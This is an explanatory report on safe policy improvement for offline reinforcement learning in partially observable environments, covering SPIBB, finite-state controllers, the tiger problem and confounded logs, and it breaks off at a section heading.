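# Safe Policy Improvement in Partially Observable Environments

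## What does safe policy improvement promise, and what changes when the state is hidden?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in offline, or batch, reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning algorithms learn to choose sequences of actions that collect reward, usually by trial and error in an environment. An offline algorithm has no access to the environment and learns from a fixed log of past decisions and their outcomes. In safe policy improvement, the algorithm is also given the policy that made those decisions (the baseline, which some papers call the behavior policy). It must compute a new policy that very probably performs no worse than the baseline, or worse only by a stated margin.

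The restriction suits settings where mistakes do serious harm or take a long time to notice. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions crop management and clinical tests, where a treatment's outcome may take years to show and a bad update can do damage in the meantime.

The textbook model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. At each step, the decision-maker sees the current state $s$, chooses an action $a$, and receives a reward $R(s,a)$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. This probability depends only on the current state and action, which is why the process is called "Markov". A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Its performance $\rho(\pi,M)$ in an MDP $M$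 is the expected sum of rewards, where a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

Write $M^*$ for the true environment, which the learner does not know, $\pi_\beta$ for the baseline and $\pi_I$ for the improved policy. The promise is then

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_I,M^*)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi_\beta,M^*)-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Here $\zeta$ is the permitted loss and $\delta$ the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. Take $\delta=0.05$. If the baseline produced a thousand independent logs and the method computed a policy from each, one would expect at most fifty of those policies to fall short of the baseline by more than $\zeta$. (Laroche and colleagues phrase the criterion in Bayesian terms: they take the one log as given and let the probability range over the environments that could have produced it.)

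"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this literature. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016) called a policy safe if it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the baseline, which amounts to $\zeta=0$. Later work mostly allows a positive $\zeta$. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out that a policy can then satisfy the inequality without improving on the baseline. They also note that the guarantee only compares the two policies, so a policy that matches a dangerous baseline is dangerous too.

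### Copying the baseline where the data run out

The obvious way to use a log is to count. If $\#_D(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ occurs in state $s$ in the log $D$, and $\#_D(s,a,s')$ the number of times $s'$ came next, the estimated transition probability is

$$\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\#_D(s,a,s')}{\#_D(s,a)} .$$

Average rewards estimate $R$ in the same way. One can then compute the best policy in the estimated model $\tilde M$ and deploy it. Laroche and colleagues call this procedure Basic RL. It is safe if every state-action pair occurs often enough in the log, but a sensible baseline avoids some actions, so those rarely appear.

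Optimisation turns these gaps into losses. Suppose an action pays off one time in five. If it is tried twice, there is a 4% chance that it pays off both times, and the estimate from counts is then 100%. Among a hundred such state-action pairs, about four would look perfect, and an optimiser would pick those. Laroche and colleagues found this effect in a gridworld of 25 squares, where a move goes in the requested direction 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions, each with a fresh log, Basic RL beat the baseline on average, but the mean of its worst 1% of runs was very poor. This happened at times even with very large logs, because some pairs still occurred only once or twice. When a uniformly random policy generated the logs instead, Basic RL was safe with about 100 or more trajectories (a trajectory is one run from start to finish).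 This is fairly direct evidence that the poor runs are caused by actions the baseline rarely takes.

The same thing can happen with learned models that are not built from counts. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the baseline almost never takes an action that leads to a region where all rewards are negative. A model trained on the baseline's experience has almost no data from that region, so errors there barely increase its training loss. The model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to one state in the region, and the best policy in the model always takes the action that leads there.

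The remedy that most of this report builds on is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), due to Laroche and colleagues. It starts from the same estimated model, and adds a count threshold $N_\wedge$. SPIBB lists all pairs that the log contains too rarely,

$$\mathcal U=\{(s,a) : \#_D(s,a)\le N_\wedge\},$$

and requires $\pi_I(a\mid s)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ for every pair on the list. In each state the remaining probability goes to whichever of the well-documented actions has the highest value in the estimated model. The algorithm evaluates the resulting policy in $\tilde M$, reassigns the free probability, and repeats until nothing changes. What comes out is the best policy in $\tilde M$ among all those that obey the constraint.

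Suppose the baseline chooses between three actions in some state with probabilities 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and the log contains them 402, 93 and 5 times. With $N_\wedge=10$, the third action keeps its probability of 0.01 regardless of how those five trials went, and the other 0.99 goes entirely to the better of the first two. If all three counts were below the threshold, SPIBB would copy the baseline in that state. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. This variant did better in most of their experiments, but they have no proof that it is safe.

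Petrik and colleagues had already aimed to mix the learned policy and the baseline state by state, objecting that earlier methods either adopted the learned policy outright or returned the baseline unchanged. They seek the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline across all models compatible with the data, which is NP-hard to find. SPIBB does not seek this optimum, but it is about as fast as Basic RL and provably satisfies the $\zeta$-$\delta$ promise, with a $\zeta$ that depends on $N_\wedge$, $\delta$ and the size of the problem. The user chooses $N_\wedge$, and a higher value reduces both the risk and the amount of change from the baseline.

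The constraint helps more when the baseline is already good. Laroche and colleagues tested this in randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, using baselines whose performance ranged between that of a uniformly random policy and the optimum. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way to the optimum, almost any policy improved on it, and Basic RL outperformed SPIBB on small logs while remaining safe. Only the SPIBB algorithms stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs when the baseline was nine tenths of the way there.

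### Hidden states, histories and beliefs

All of this assumes that the log records the state, which it often can't. For example, a company that maintains pumps cares about the wear inside each pump but sees only inspection results, which are sometimes wrong. Its log contains these results and its decisions to keep the pump running or service it, made according to some schedule. The company wants a better schedule for the next pump. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) gives this kind of predictive maintenance and the conservation of endangered species as motivating applications.

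The model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to an MDP a finite set $Z$ of observations and an observation function $O$. After action $a$ leads to state $s'$, the decision-maker does not see $s'$ but receives observation $z$ with probability $O(z\mid s',a)$. The decision-maker knows only the history of observations and actions so far, $h=z_1a_1z_2a_2\dots z_t$, so a policy in a POMDP maps histories, rather than states, to distributions over actions.

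A history matters for what it reveals about the hidden state. The belief $b(s\mid h)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ given history $h$, and Bayes' rule updates it after each action and observation:

$$b(s'\mid haz)\ \propto\ O(z\mid s',a)\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s\mid h).$$

Suppose that one pump in ten is worn, that an inspection flags a worn pump 80% of the time and a sound one 20% of the time, and that no wear occurs between inspections. One flag raises the probability that the pump is worn from 10% to 31%, and a second raises it to 64%. The latest observation is a flag in both cases, but servicing the pump may be a waste of money after one flag and overdue after two. The belief, which here is the probability of wear given all the inspections so far, is as good as the whole history for choosing actions.

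There is a formal way to get rid of the hidden state. The history MDP takes whole histories as its states. From history $h$, action $a$ and observation $z$ lead to the longer history $haz$, with

$$T_{\mathcal H}(haz\mid h,a)=\sum_{s}b(s\mid h)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,O(z\mid s',a),\qquad R_{\mathcal H}(h,a)=\sum_{s}b(s\mid h)\,R(s,a).$$

The decision-maker always knows its own history, so this is an ordinary, fully observable MDP, and it is equivalent to the POMDP.

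### Policies with a finite memory

Real schedules do not consult the entire past. They remember a little, such as whether the previous inspection raised a flag. A finite-state controller (FSC) makes this precise. It has a finite set $\mathcal N$ of memory nodes, a starting node $n^0$, an action rule $\psi$ and an update rule $\eta$. In node $n$, on observing $z$, the controller draws its action from $\psi(a\mid n,z)$ and then moves to node $\eta(n,z,a)$. A maintenance schedule that usually waits for two flags in a row needs only two nodes:

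| Memory node | Inspection result | Action (probability) | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| no recent flag | clean | run (1) | no recent flag |
| no recent flag | flag | run (0.95) | one flag |
| no recent flag | flag | service (0.05) | no recent flag |
| one flag | clean | run (1) | no recent flag |
| one flag | flag | service (0.9) | no recent flag |
| one flag | flag | run (0.1) | one flag |

The occasional departures from the rule are useful because a log without early servicing contains no evidence about its effects. They are also why $\eta$ takes the action as an argument, since the next node after a first flag depends on whether the company serviced the pump. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an update that depends only on the node and observation. This loses no information, because the paper's controllers are deterministic, so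 the node and observation already determine the action.

### Why SPIBB does not carry over directly

The history MDP is an MDP, so SPIBB can run on it, but it has infinitely many states, and a trajectory never visits the same one twice because every step makes the history longer. With two inspection results and two actions, there are $2^{10}\times 2^{9}=524{,}288$ possible histories containing ten observations. A log of 10,000 trajectories can contain at most 10,000 of these, under 2%, and would then contain each only once. Some histories are far more common than others, which helps with the short ones. For long histories, practically every count falls below any reasonable $N_\wedge$, so SPIBB copies the baseline nearly everywhere. The guarantee also becomes empty, since the permitted loss $\zeta$ grows with the number of states.

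Discounting makes it possible to cut histories short. With $\gamma=0.95$, everything after the 90th step is worth at most 1% of the largest possible return, so it can be ignored if a 1% error is acceptable. Even then, there are more than $10^{53}$ pump histories of 90 steps.

In general, an optimal policy cannot make do with a finite memory either. In the pump example, each flag multiplies the odds of wear by four and each clean result divides them by four. After fifty clean inspections, it takes 52 flags before wear becomes the likelier explanation. A policy that acts on the exact belief has to keep a count that can grow without limit, and no finite set of nodes can hold it. Simão and colleagues note the computational consequence, which is that finding optimal policies for POMDPs over an infinite horizon is undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether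 some policy achieves an expected return above that threshold. This holds even when the model is fully known, and a learner with only a log knows less. It also holds when observations carry no information. A deterministic policy is then an endless list of actions, and whether some list succeeds with high enough probability is a known undecidable question about probabilistic automata.

The result is less discouraging for safe policy improvement than it sounds, because it concerns exact optimality. With discounted rewards, finite-state controllers come arbitrarily close to the optimum as the number of nodes grows. However, *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) notes that even approximation is undecidable for undiscounted goals such as eventually reaching a target state.

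Safe policy improvement only requires a policy no worse than the baseline, so one can fix the memory and look for better actions within it, which is a far more tractable problem than finding an optimum. A POMDP and a given controller together form a finite Markov chain, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that checking a safety property of that chain takes only polynomial time. Searching for a policy is harder. Deciding whether policies can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is undecidable in general and NP-complete when the memory has a constant size, as *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) proves. A standard way to handle fixed memory, also used in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025), is to add the memory to what the policy observes, which makes a finite-memory policy memoryless. Simão and colleagues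 do this with the pair of memory node and observation, assuming that the infinite history MDP collapses into a finite one.

According to the 2023 paper, earlier work on safe improvement in POMDPs covered only memoryless policies, which choose actions from the current observation alone. Little work has addressed the partially observable case since. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, state the guarantee for MDPs and cite only the 2023 paper for partial observability. Delgrange and colleagues extend safe improvement to large state spaces and to learning during interaction, but also in MDPs. Galesloot and colleagues (May 2026) assume that the log records the state.

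## Why must the baseline's memory be part of the data?

A typical log records the controller's observations, actions and rewards, but often omits its memory node at each step. SPIBB can fail badly, even with unlimited data, if it is run on counts that ignore the node and treat the latest observation as the state. A small game illustrates how.

### Two doors and a forgotten count

The game is the tiger problem, a standard test for POMDP algorithms that Simão and colleagues also use. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The player can listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time, or open a door, which ends the game. Opening the safe door gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Rewards are not discounted. All figures for this game are illustrative and calculated from these rules, not taken from a paper.

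Suppose the baseline remembers how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. When this lead is two, it opens the opposite door. When the lead is one, it usually listens again, but opens the opposite door 10% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the tiger is on the leading side, which at a lead of two is $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)=97.0\%$.

| Lead | Chance that the tiger is on the leading side | Baseline's choice | Average reward for opening the opposite door |
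|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | listen | −45 (either door) |
| 1 | 85% | listen (90%) or open (10%) | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | open | +6.68 |

The value at a lead of one is $0.85\times 10-0.15\times 100=-6.5$, so the early openings are mistakes. The baseline still makes money overall. Write $V_0$ and $V_1$ for its expected total reward from a lead of zero and a lead of one. At a lead of one, the next sound agrees with the leading side with probability $0.85^2+0.15^2=0.745$, and otherwise the lead returns to zero. Therefore

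$$V_0=-1+V_1,\qquad V_1=0.1\,(-6.5)+0.9\,\big(-1+0.745\times 6.68+0.255\,V_0\big),$$

which gives $V_0=+2.50$.

Now delete the count and keep only the last sound. Take 1,000 occasions on which the baseline has just reached a lead of one to the left. It can only get there from a lead of zero, so the last sound was "left". It opens the right door early on 100 of these occasions, at an average of −6.5. On the other 900 it listens again, and about 670 times it hears "left" again and opens the right door, at an average of +6.68. Without the count, all 770 openings look the same ("heard left, opened right"), and their average reward is

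$$\frac{100\times(-6.5)+670.5\times 6.68}{770.5}=+4.97 .$$

In the model estimated from these data, opening the door immediately is worth 4.97 and listening once more before opening is worth 3.97. The best policy in the model therefore listens once and opens the opposite door. Its predicted total is $-1+4.97=+3.97$, which looks like an improvement on 2.50, but its true total is $-1-6.5=-7.5$.

More data do not help. Every game ends with an opening, so 10,000 games contain about 5,000 cases of "heard left, opened right". The standard error of their average is about 0.3, so the estimate is precise, but it is an estimate of a different quantity from the one the optimiser needs.

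Comparing the model with the log on returns alone does not reveal the problem either. The baseline, which generated the data, listens 2.47 times per game on average, so its return under the model is $-2.47+4.97=+2.50$, which is exactly right. The model is still wrong about the policy derived from it.

### What the counts estimate

In general, suppose that the log contains observation $z$ and action $a$ but not the memory node $n$. With more and more data, the average reward for this pair approaches

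$$\sum_{n}\Pr{}^{\pi_\beta}(n\mid z,a)\;R(\langle n,z\rangle,a).$$

The rewards $R(\langle n,z\rangle,a)$ are averages over the possible hidden states in each situation, with weights that depend on the baseline. In the game, the weights are 13% for a lead of one and 87% for a lead of two, because the baseline mostly waits for the second sound. If the baseline had opened early half the time, the average reward would have been −0.87, and if it had always opened early, −6.5, even with the same doors, tiger and sounds. The new policy always opens at a lead of one, so once it is running, the weights become 100% and 0%, and the estimate used to justify it no longer applies. Estimated transition probabilities have the same problem.

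A second round of logging would not fix the mistake. The new log would contain an average of −6.5 but no games in which the player listened twice, so SPIBB would have no data to support listening again and would keep the bad policy.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, study this kind of dependence under the name policy confounding. They consider a shortened description $\Phi(s)$ of the state, which keeps some variables and drops others. A policy $\pi$ confounds the description if, for some state and action,

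$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for transition probabilities. The left side covers only the situations that $\pi$ actually brings about. The do-operator, which comes from causal inference, stands for setting the description to a given value by intervention, so the right side covers every situation that fits the description, whether or not $\pi$ would ever get there. In the two-door game, "heard left" fits a lead of two, a lead of one and a lead of zero (after hearing "right" and then "left"). Opening the right door is worth +6.68, −6.5 and −45 respectively. The baseline never opens a door in the last of these situations, so nothing in the average of 4.97 warns against it.

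In the main example from Suau and colleagues, an agent in a maze sees a green or purple signal at the start and must later choose between a green and a purple goal. Reaching the goal that matches the signal earns +1, and reaching the other earns −1. A trained agent goes up after green and down after purple. From then on it can infer the signal from its location, so it can forget the signal without doing any worse. When the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slip from one path to the other, agents trained with PPO (a popular algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience) could no longer choose the correct goal. The paper also proves a general version: if a policy makes it possible to drop a variable that the task otherwise requires, that policy confounds the shortened description.

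The maze is in one way worse than the two doors. Someone with the full sequence of sounds could notice that opening a door after "left, left" yields more reward than opening one after a single "left". But in the maze, location predicts rewards perfectly on every trajectory the trained agent produces, so nothing in its log would reveal the missing variable.

More varied data helped in these experiments. DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, coped with the ice when it kept its last 100,000 steps but not when it kept only 10,000, because nearly all the steps in the smaller store eventually came from similar policies. With the smaller store, DQN coped if it kept choosing random actions 10% of the time. PPO also coped in this maze when random actions replaced 20% of its choices, but random actions weren't enough in another environment. An offline learner can't apply these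 remedies once the data has been collected, so it is limited to the variety the baseline produced. The experiments all used small gridworlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how much the effect matters in realistic settings.

A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), reserves the term for agents that help create the misleading correlation, not those that only imitate others. Safe policy improvement is a mixed case by that standard, because the baseline creates the correlation and a different policy is affected by it, but the arithmetic is the same whether or not the term applies.

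### Copying a policy that has a memory

SPIBB protects against bad estimates by copying the baseline where data are scarce, and this also depends on the memory. If the algorithm sees only the last sound, it can at best record how often the baseline takes each action after that sound. A game has 2.47 sounds on average and one opening, so the algorithm would estimate that after any sound the baseline opens the opposite door with probability 40.6% and otherwise listens again.

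This policy listens as often as the baseline on average, but it stops at random moments rather than when the evidence agrees. Its last sound is correct only 85% of the time, so opening is worth −6.5 and its total is $-2.47-6.5=-8.97$.

Adjusting the count threshold $N_\wedge$ therefore cannot help. With 10,000 games and a threshold below about 5,000, SPIBB treats the opening as well documented and returns the policy worth −7.5. With a higher, more cautious threshold, it keeps the opening probability at 40.6% and returns a worse policy, worth −8.97. Simão and colleagues found a related problem in their experiments, where raising the threshold alone did not guarantee improvement if the memory was too short.

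It might seem that the trouble lies in estimating the baseline from data at all, but in a fully observable problem this works. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace the unknown baseline with its observed frequencies, $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\#_D(s,a)/\#_D(s)$. They prove that the permitted loss then grows by only

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}},$$

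where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $N$ the number of trajectories, while the permitted failure probability grows by $2\delta'$. The proof splits the difference between the new policy and the true baseline into two parts. The first part compares the new policy with the estimated baseline, and the ordinary SPIBB guarantee covers it. The second part compares the estimated baseline with the true one, and it shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, because in an MDP the baseline really is a function of the state.

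For the two doors with only the last sound, the first part is $-7.5-(-8.97)=+1.47$. In a sense, SPIBB has worked, since the new policy is better than the one it was given to improve. The second part is $-8.97-2.50=-11.47$, and no amount of data changes it. The two parts add up to a loss of 10 against the policy that was actually running.

### Recovering the memory by replaying the log

The missing memory is often easy to restore. Suppose a game's record reads "right, left, left, left, opened the right door". Anyone who knows the counting rule can work out the lead at each step: one to the right, zero, one to the left, then two to the left. With the lead restored, an improver could distinguish the openings worth −6.5 from those worth +6.68, and would stop opening early.

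The same method works for any finite-state controller with a deterministic update rule $\eta$. One can start from the known first node $n^0$ and compute $n_{t+1}=\eta(n_t,z_t,a_t)$ for each step of the log. Simão and colleagues define $\eta$ as deterministic and assume that the dataset contains the pair $\langle n_t,z_t\rangle$ at every step, so it makes no difference whether the nodes were recorded at the time or are computed later. Replay does not require the action probabilities $\psi$, which one can estimate from frequencies once the nodes are available, as in the 2020 method, provided that node-observation pairs behave like the states of an MDP.

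Replay needs an unbroken record of everything that $\eta$ takes as input. If the log starts in the middle of a game, the player's lead at that point is unknown. How much this matters depends on the controller. In the pump schedule from the previous section, an inspection result and the action that followed it determine the next node (a flag followed by "run" leads to "one flag", everything else to "no recent flag"), so a log that starts midway is missing only its first node. If the controller instead counted inspections since installation, replay could not recover any of the nodes from such a log.

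Random updates are harder. If the controller sometimes forgets a flag by chance and the log does not say when, replay only gives a probability for each node. One can still compute how likely the baseline was to take each action after a given history,

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid h)=\sum_n \Pr(n\mid h)\,\psi(a\mid n,z).$$

But the number of times the controller was in node $n$ and saw $z$ is no longer definite, so the threshold can't be applied exactly. The practical solution is to log the node when the controller makes each decision, which adds almost no overhead if the controller is software.

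The new controller also needs the baseline's memory when it runs, because it can't copy the baseline without tracking which node the baseline would be in. It can store more than the baseline does. For example, a controller that stores the last three observations can always compute what one that stores only the last two would do, but not vice versa.

All of this usually fails for a human decision-maker, because nobody can write down $\eta$. For example, a maintenance engineer may remember that a certain pump sounded odd last spring. This is a more serious problem than forgotten observations, because the odd sound was never in the log.

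### When the baseline saw more than the log contains

In a variant of the two-door game, the baseline listens once, then looks through a keyhole and opens the safe door. It earns $-1+10=+9$ per game. The log contains the sounds, the doors and the rewards, but not what the baseline saw through the keyhole. After hearing "left", the baseline opened the right door 85% of the time and the left door 15% of the time. Both choices look equally good in the log because every opening has a reward of +10.

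Without the keyhole, a policy that always opens the door opposite the sound earns −7.5 in total, and one that always opens the door the sound came from earns −84.5. Copying the baseline's frequencies earns −19.05, because the new policy makes the same choices in the same proportions but not in the right games. Unlike in the first game, the complete history doesn't help, because each history consists of a single sound and doesn't include what determined the baseline's choice. Copying would work only if the same person kept making the decisions with the same keyhole.

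Statisticians call a log like this confounded. A hidden variable affects both the action and its outcome, so the two are associated for reasons other than the action's effect. A log is unconfounded if the baseline's choices depend only on what the log contains,

$$\Pr(a_t\mid h_t,s_t)=\Pr(a_t\mid h_t).$$

A memory of past observations does not violate this condition, even if nobody recorded it. The first two-door log is unconfounded given full histories and becomes misleading only when someone discards them. Zhang and Jiang (2025) make the same distinction in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*. They study unconfounded logs, let the baseline depend on the history (which brings its own statistical difficulty), and assume that its action probabilities are known. Simão and colleagues also assume there is no confounding, which is reasonable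 when a computer runs a schedule but less so when an engineer who can hear the pump chooses the actions.

Medical records are the standard example. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that clinicians act on what they see and on conversations with patients, which are rarely recorded in a usable form. They consider the no-confounding assumption almost always false when the baseline is unknown, and note that even automated systems in technology companies depend on unlogged features.

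*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses hormone replacement therapy to show how large the consequences of confounding can be. An observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. The parallel clinical trial, which assigned the treatment at random, had to stop the treatment arm early because heart disease was dangerously more common in it. Prescriptions then fell by 80%.

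### Using noisy traces of the hidden state

If the observations carry information about the hidden variable, they can sometimes replace it. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) studies how to estimate a new policy's expected return in the extreme case where the baseline acts on the hidden state itself and the new policy sees only observations. The usual method, importance sampling, weights each logged trajectory by the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing those actions to the baseline's. This requires the baseline's probabilities given the hidden state, which can't be estimated without seeing that state. Using its probabilities given the history instead leads to errors. In an example with six states and two observations, with one reward parameter set to 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's formulas give a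 return of about 0.59 for the baseline and 0.12 for the new policy. Importance sampling estimates the new policy's return at 0.62, wrongly ranking it above the baseline.

The solution treats consecutive observations as two independent noisy views of the same hidden state. For each action $a_i$, it forms the matrix $P^b(Z_i\mid a_i,Z_{i-1})$ of the probabilities of each current observation given each previous one, among the cases where the baseline took $a_i$. If there are at least as many observations as hidden states and all these matrices are invertible, products of such matrices and their inverses, all determined by the log alone, give the exact expected reward of any policy that acts on observed histories.

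The two-door example shows when the matrix is invertible. Suppose that the player hears two sounds before opening a door, and that the baseline ignores them and relies on the keyhole. If the baseline always opens the safe door, then whenever it opens the right door the tiger is on the left, and the second sound is "left" 85% of the time whatever the first one was. The two rows of the matrix are therefore equal, so it has no inverse. No method could learn from this log how bad it is to open the right door with the tiger behind it, because the log contains no such case. If instead the keyhole misleads the baseline one time in ten, then among openings of the right door the second sound is "left" 84% of the time after a first "left" and 58% after a first "right". The rows now differ, so the matrix is invertible and the correction is possible.

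Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a refined version, which splits the state into an observed and a hidden part, on a simulated doctor whose mood and impression of the patient influence treatment. In a typical environment, their estimate stayed accurate as confounding increased, but importance sampling wrongly rated the new policy as better once the confounding parameter passed 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used ten million trajectories of four steps each, and each variable had only four possible values. In a second environment, found by searching for difficult cases, the matrices were nearly non-invertible and the estimates became erratic.

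I would not call this a safety guarantee in the sense of $\zeta$ and $\delta$.

The theorem gives the exact return when the probabilities in the matrices are known, but it doesn't bound the error when they are estimated from a finite log. It is also poorly suited to a baseline with its own memory. The memory can be treated as part of the hidden state, but this multiplies the number of hidden states, and the theorem requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

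### Putting a limit on the confounding

The alternative is to assume a limit on the hidden variable's influence without identifying it. Namkoong and colleagues express this limit as a number $\Gamma\ge 1$. Unrecorded information may change the odds of choosing one action over another by at most a factor of $\Gamma$ between two patients with the same recorded history. $\Gamma=1$ means no confounding.

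Over many decisions, even a small $\Gamma$ can heavily bias the estimated values of policies. In one illustration, a hidden fair coin determines the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and the actions have no effect on it, but the coin also influences every choice the baseline makes. With $\Gamma=1.5$, the baseline picks the first of two actions 55% of the time after heads and 45% after tails. After ten decisions, a trajectory in which it always picked the first action is $1.5^{5}\approx 7.6$ times as likely under heads as under tails. Even with unlimited data, the estimated average outcome is therefore 0.88 for "always pick the first action" and 0.12 for "never pick it", though the true average is 0.5 for both.

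Namkoong and colleagues conclude that evaluation is nearly always open to doubt if confounding can affect every decision. They get useful results by assuming that it affects only one, at a known time. In sepsis treatment, this might be the first decision about antibiotics, after which the team follows protocols based on recorded measurements. Their method computes a policy's worst possible return for a given $\Gamma$, and they prove that their estimate of this bound converges to the correct value as data accumulate. In a sepsis simulation with a true $\Gamma$ of 5, the bounds favoured giving antibiotics at the start until the assumed $\Gamma$ reached 5.6. With a cruder bound, which scales the rewards by $\Gamma$, this preference disappeared at 1.75.

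Kallus and Zhou come closest to the promise of safe policy improvement, but for problems with a single decision. Let $\tilde W$ be one divided by the estimated probability that a patient with these recorded features received the treatment they did. The true value $W$, which also takes the hidden information into account, may lie anywhere in

$$1+\tfrac{1}{\Gamma}(\tilde W-1)\ \le\ W\ \le\ 1+\Gamma(\tilde W-1).$$

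For an estimated probability of 50% and $\Gamma=1.5$, the true probability may be anything from 40% to 60%. The algorithm picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a baseline, over all weights these ranges allow. If the baseline is among the candidates, this worst-case loss is at most zero, because choosing the baseline gives exactly zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true loss exceeds the computed worst case by at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of patients.

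Their baseline need not be the policy that produced the data. It is typically a simple rule, such as "treat nobody" or an existing guideline, which anyone can follow without private information. This avoids the copying problem, but the new policy is then not guaranteed to do as well as the clinicians who made the logged decisions. They may well do better than the guideline because they see more. The guarantee also depends on $\Gamma$ being large enough, which cannot be confirmed from the data. Kallus and Zhou suggest calibrating it against recorded variables, by asking whether a hidden factor could plausibly matter as much as age or sex.

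Two papers from 2025 build on this approach, both for single decisions. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* derives tighter bounds and extends them to the problem of improving on a baseline. Its estimator outperformed Kallus and Zhou's in simulations as confounding grew. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* maximises the worst-case gain over any given baseline.

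Most work on sequential decisions relies on traces of the hidden variable. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses them to correct a learned model's reward estimates when the baseline acted on a hidden context. According to the overview in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such traces can also yield valid intervals for a policy's return in a confounded POMDP from a finite log, though the intervals are wider than they would be without confounding.

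An interval of this kind could support a safety check, because confounding does not affect the estimate of the baseline's own return. That estimate is the average return in the log, which already reflects any unrecorded information the baseline used. If the lower end of the new policy's interval is above this average, after allowing for sampling error in both, the new policy is very probably better. Otherwise, the people who made the original decisions can keep making them.

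## How does the finite-state-controller method work?

Once the log contains the baseline's memory node at every step, Simão and colleagues treat each pair of node and current observation as a state and run SPIBB on these states. The inputs are the log $D$, the baseline's controller $\langle\mathcal N,n^0,\psi,\eta\rangle$, the count threshold $N_\wedge$ and the permitted failure probability $\delta$. The output is another controller, $\langle\mathcal N,n^0,\psi',\eta\rangle$, with the same nodes, starting node and update rule but different action probabilities.

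The user needs $\delta$ after the algorithm has run, to calculate how large a loss $\zeta$ the guarantee allows for the chosen $N_\wedge$. The algorithm never uses $\delta$ to choose actions.

### Turning the log into a model

The first step is to label the log. In the two-door game, let the node be the lead before the latest sound. The baseline always opens a door when the lead reaches two, so it needs only three nodes: level, one left and one right. Before the first sound, the observation is "silence". The game "right, left, left, left, opened the right door" then becomes:

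| Node | Observation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| level | silence | listen | −1 |
| level | right | listen | −1 |
| one right | left | listen | −1 |
| level | left | listen | −1 |
| one left | left | open right door | +10 |

The last row is a lead of two, because the node was already "one left" when another "left" arrived.

Write $x=\langle n,z\rangle$ for a node-observation pair. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities $\tilde T(x'\mid x,a)$ and average rewards $\tilde R(x,a)$ from counts, exactly as in an MDP but with pairs in place of states. These are estimates of a finite-history MDP with transition probabilities

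$$T_H(\langle n',z'\rangle\mid\langle n,z\rangle,a)=\mathbb 1[n'=\eta(n,z,a)]\sum_s b(s\mid\langle n,z\rangle)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,O(z'\mid s',a)$$

and rewards $R_H(\langle n,z\rangle,a)=\sum_s b(s\mid\langle n,z\rangle)R(s,a)$. The first factor is 1 if the update rule leads from $n$ to $n'$ and 0 otherwise. The rest is the probability of observing $z'$ next. The learner does not know the belief $b$, the transition function $T$ or the observation function $O$, but it does not need them separately, because the counts estimate the whole product. Since $\eta$ is deterministic, the only random part of a transition is the next observation. An action therefore has at most $|Z|$ possible successors, however many nodes the controller has.

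(In the paper's own version of this formula, $\eta$ takes the next observation $z'$ as its input, although the paper's definition of a controller uses the current one. Either convention works if the log and the new controller share it.)

The formula makes sense only if all histories that end in the same pair are equivalent for predicting rewards and observations, which the paper assumes. This is true of every situation the baseline reaches in the two-door game, because each pair determines the lead and the lead determines the belief.

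### Choosing the new action probabilities

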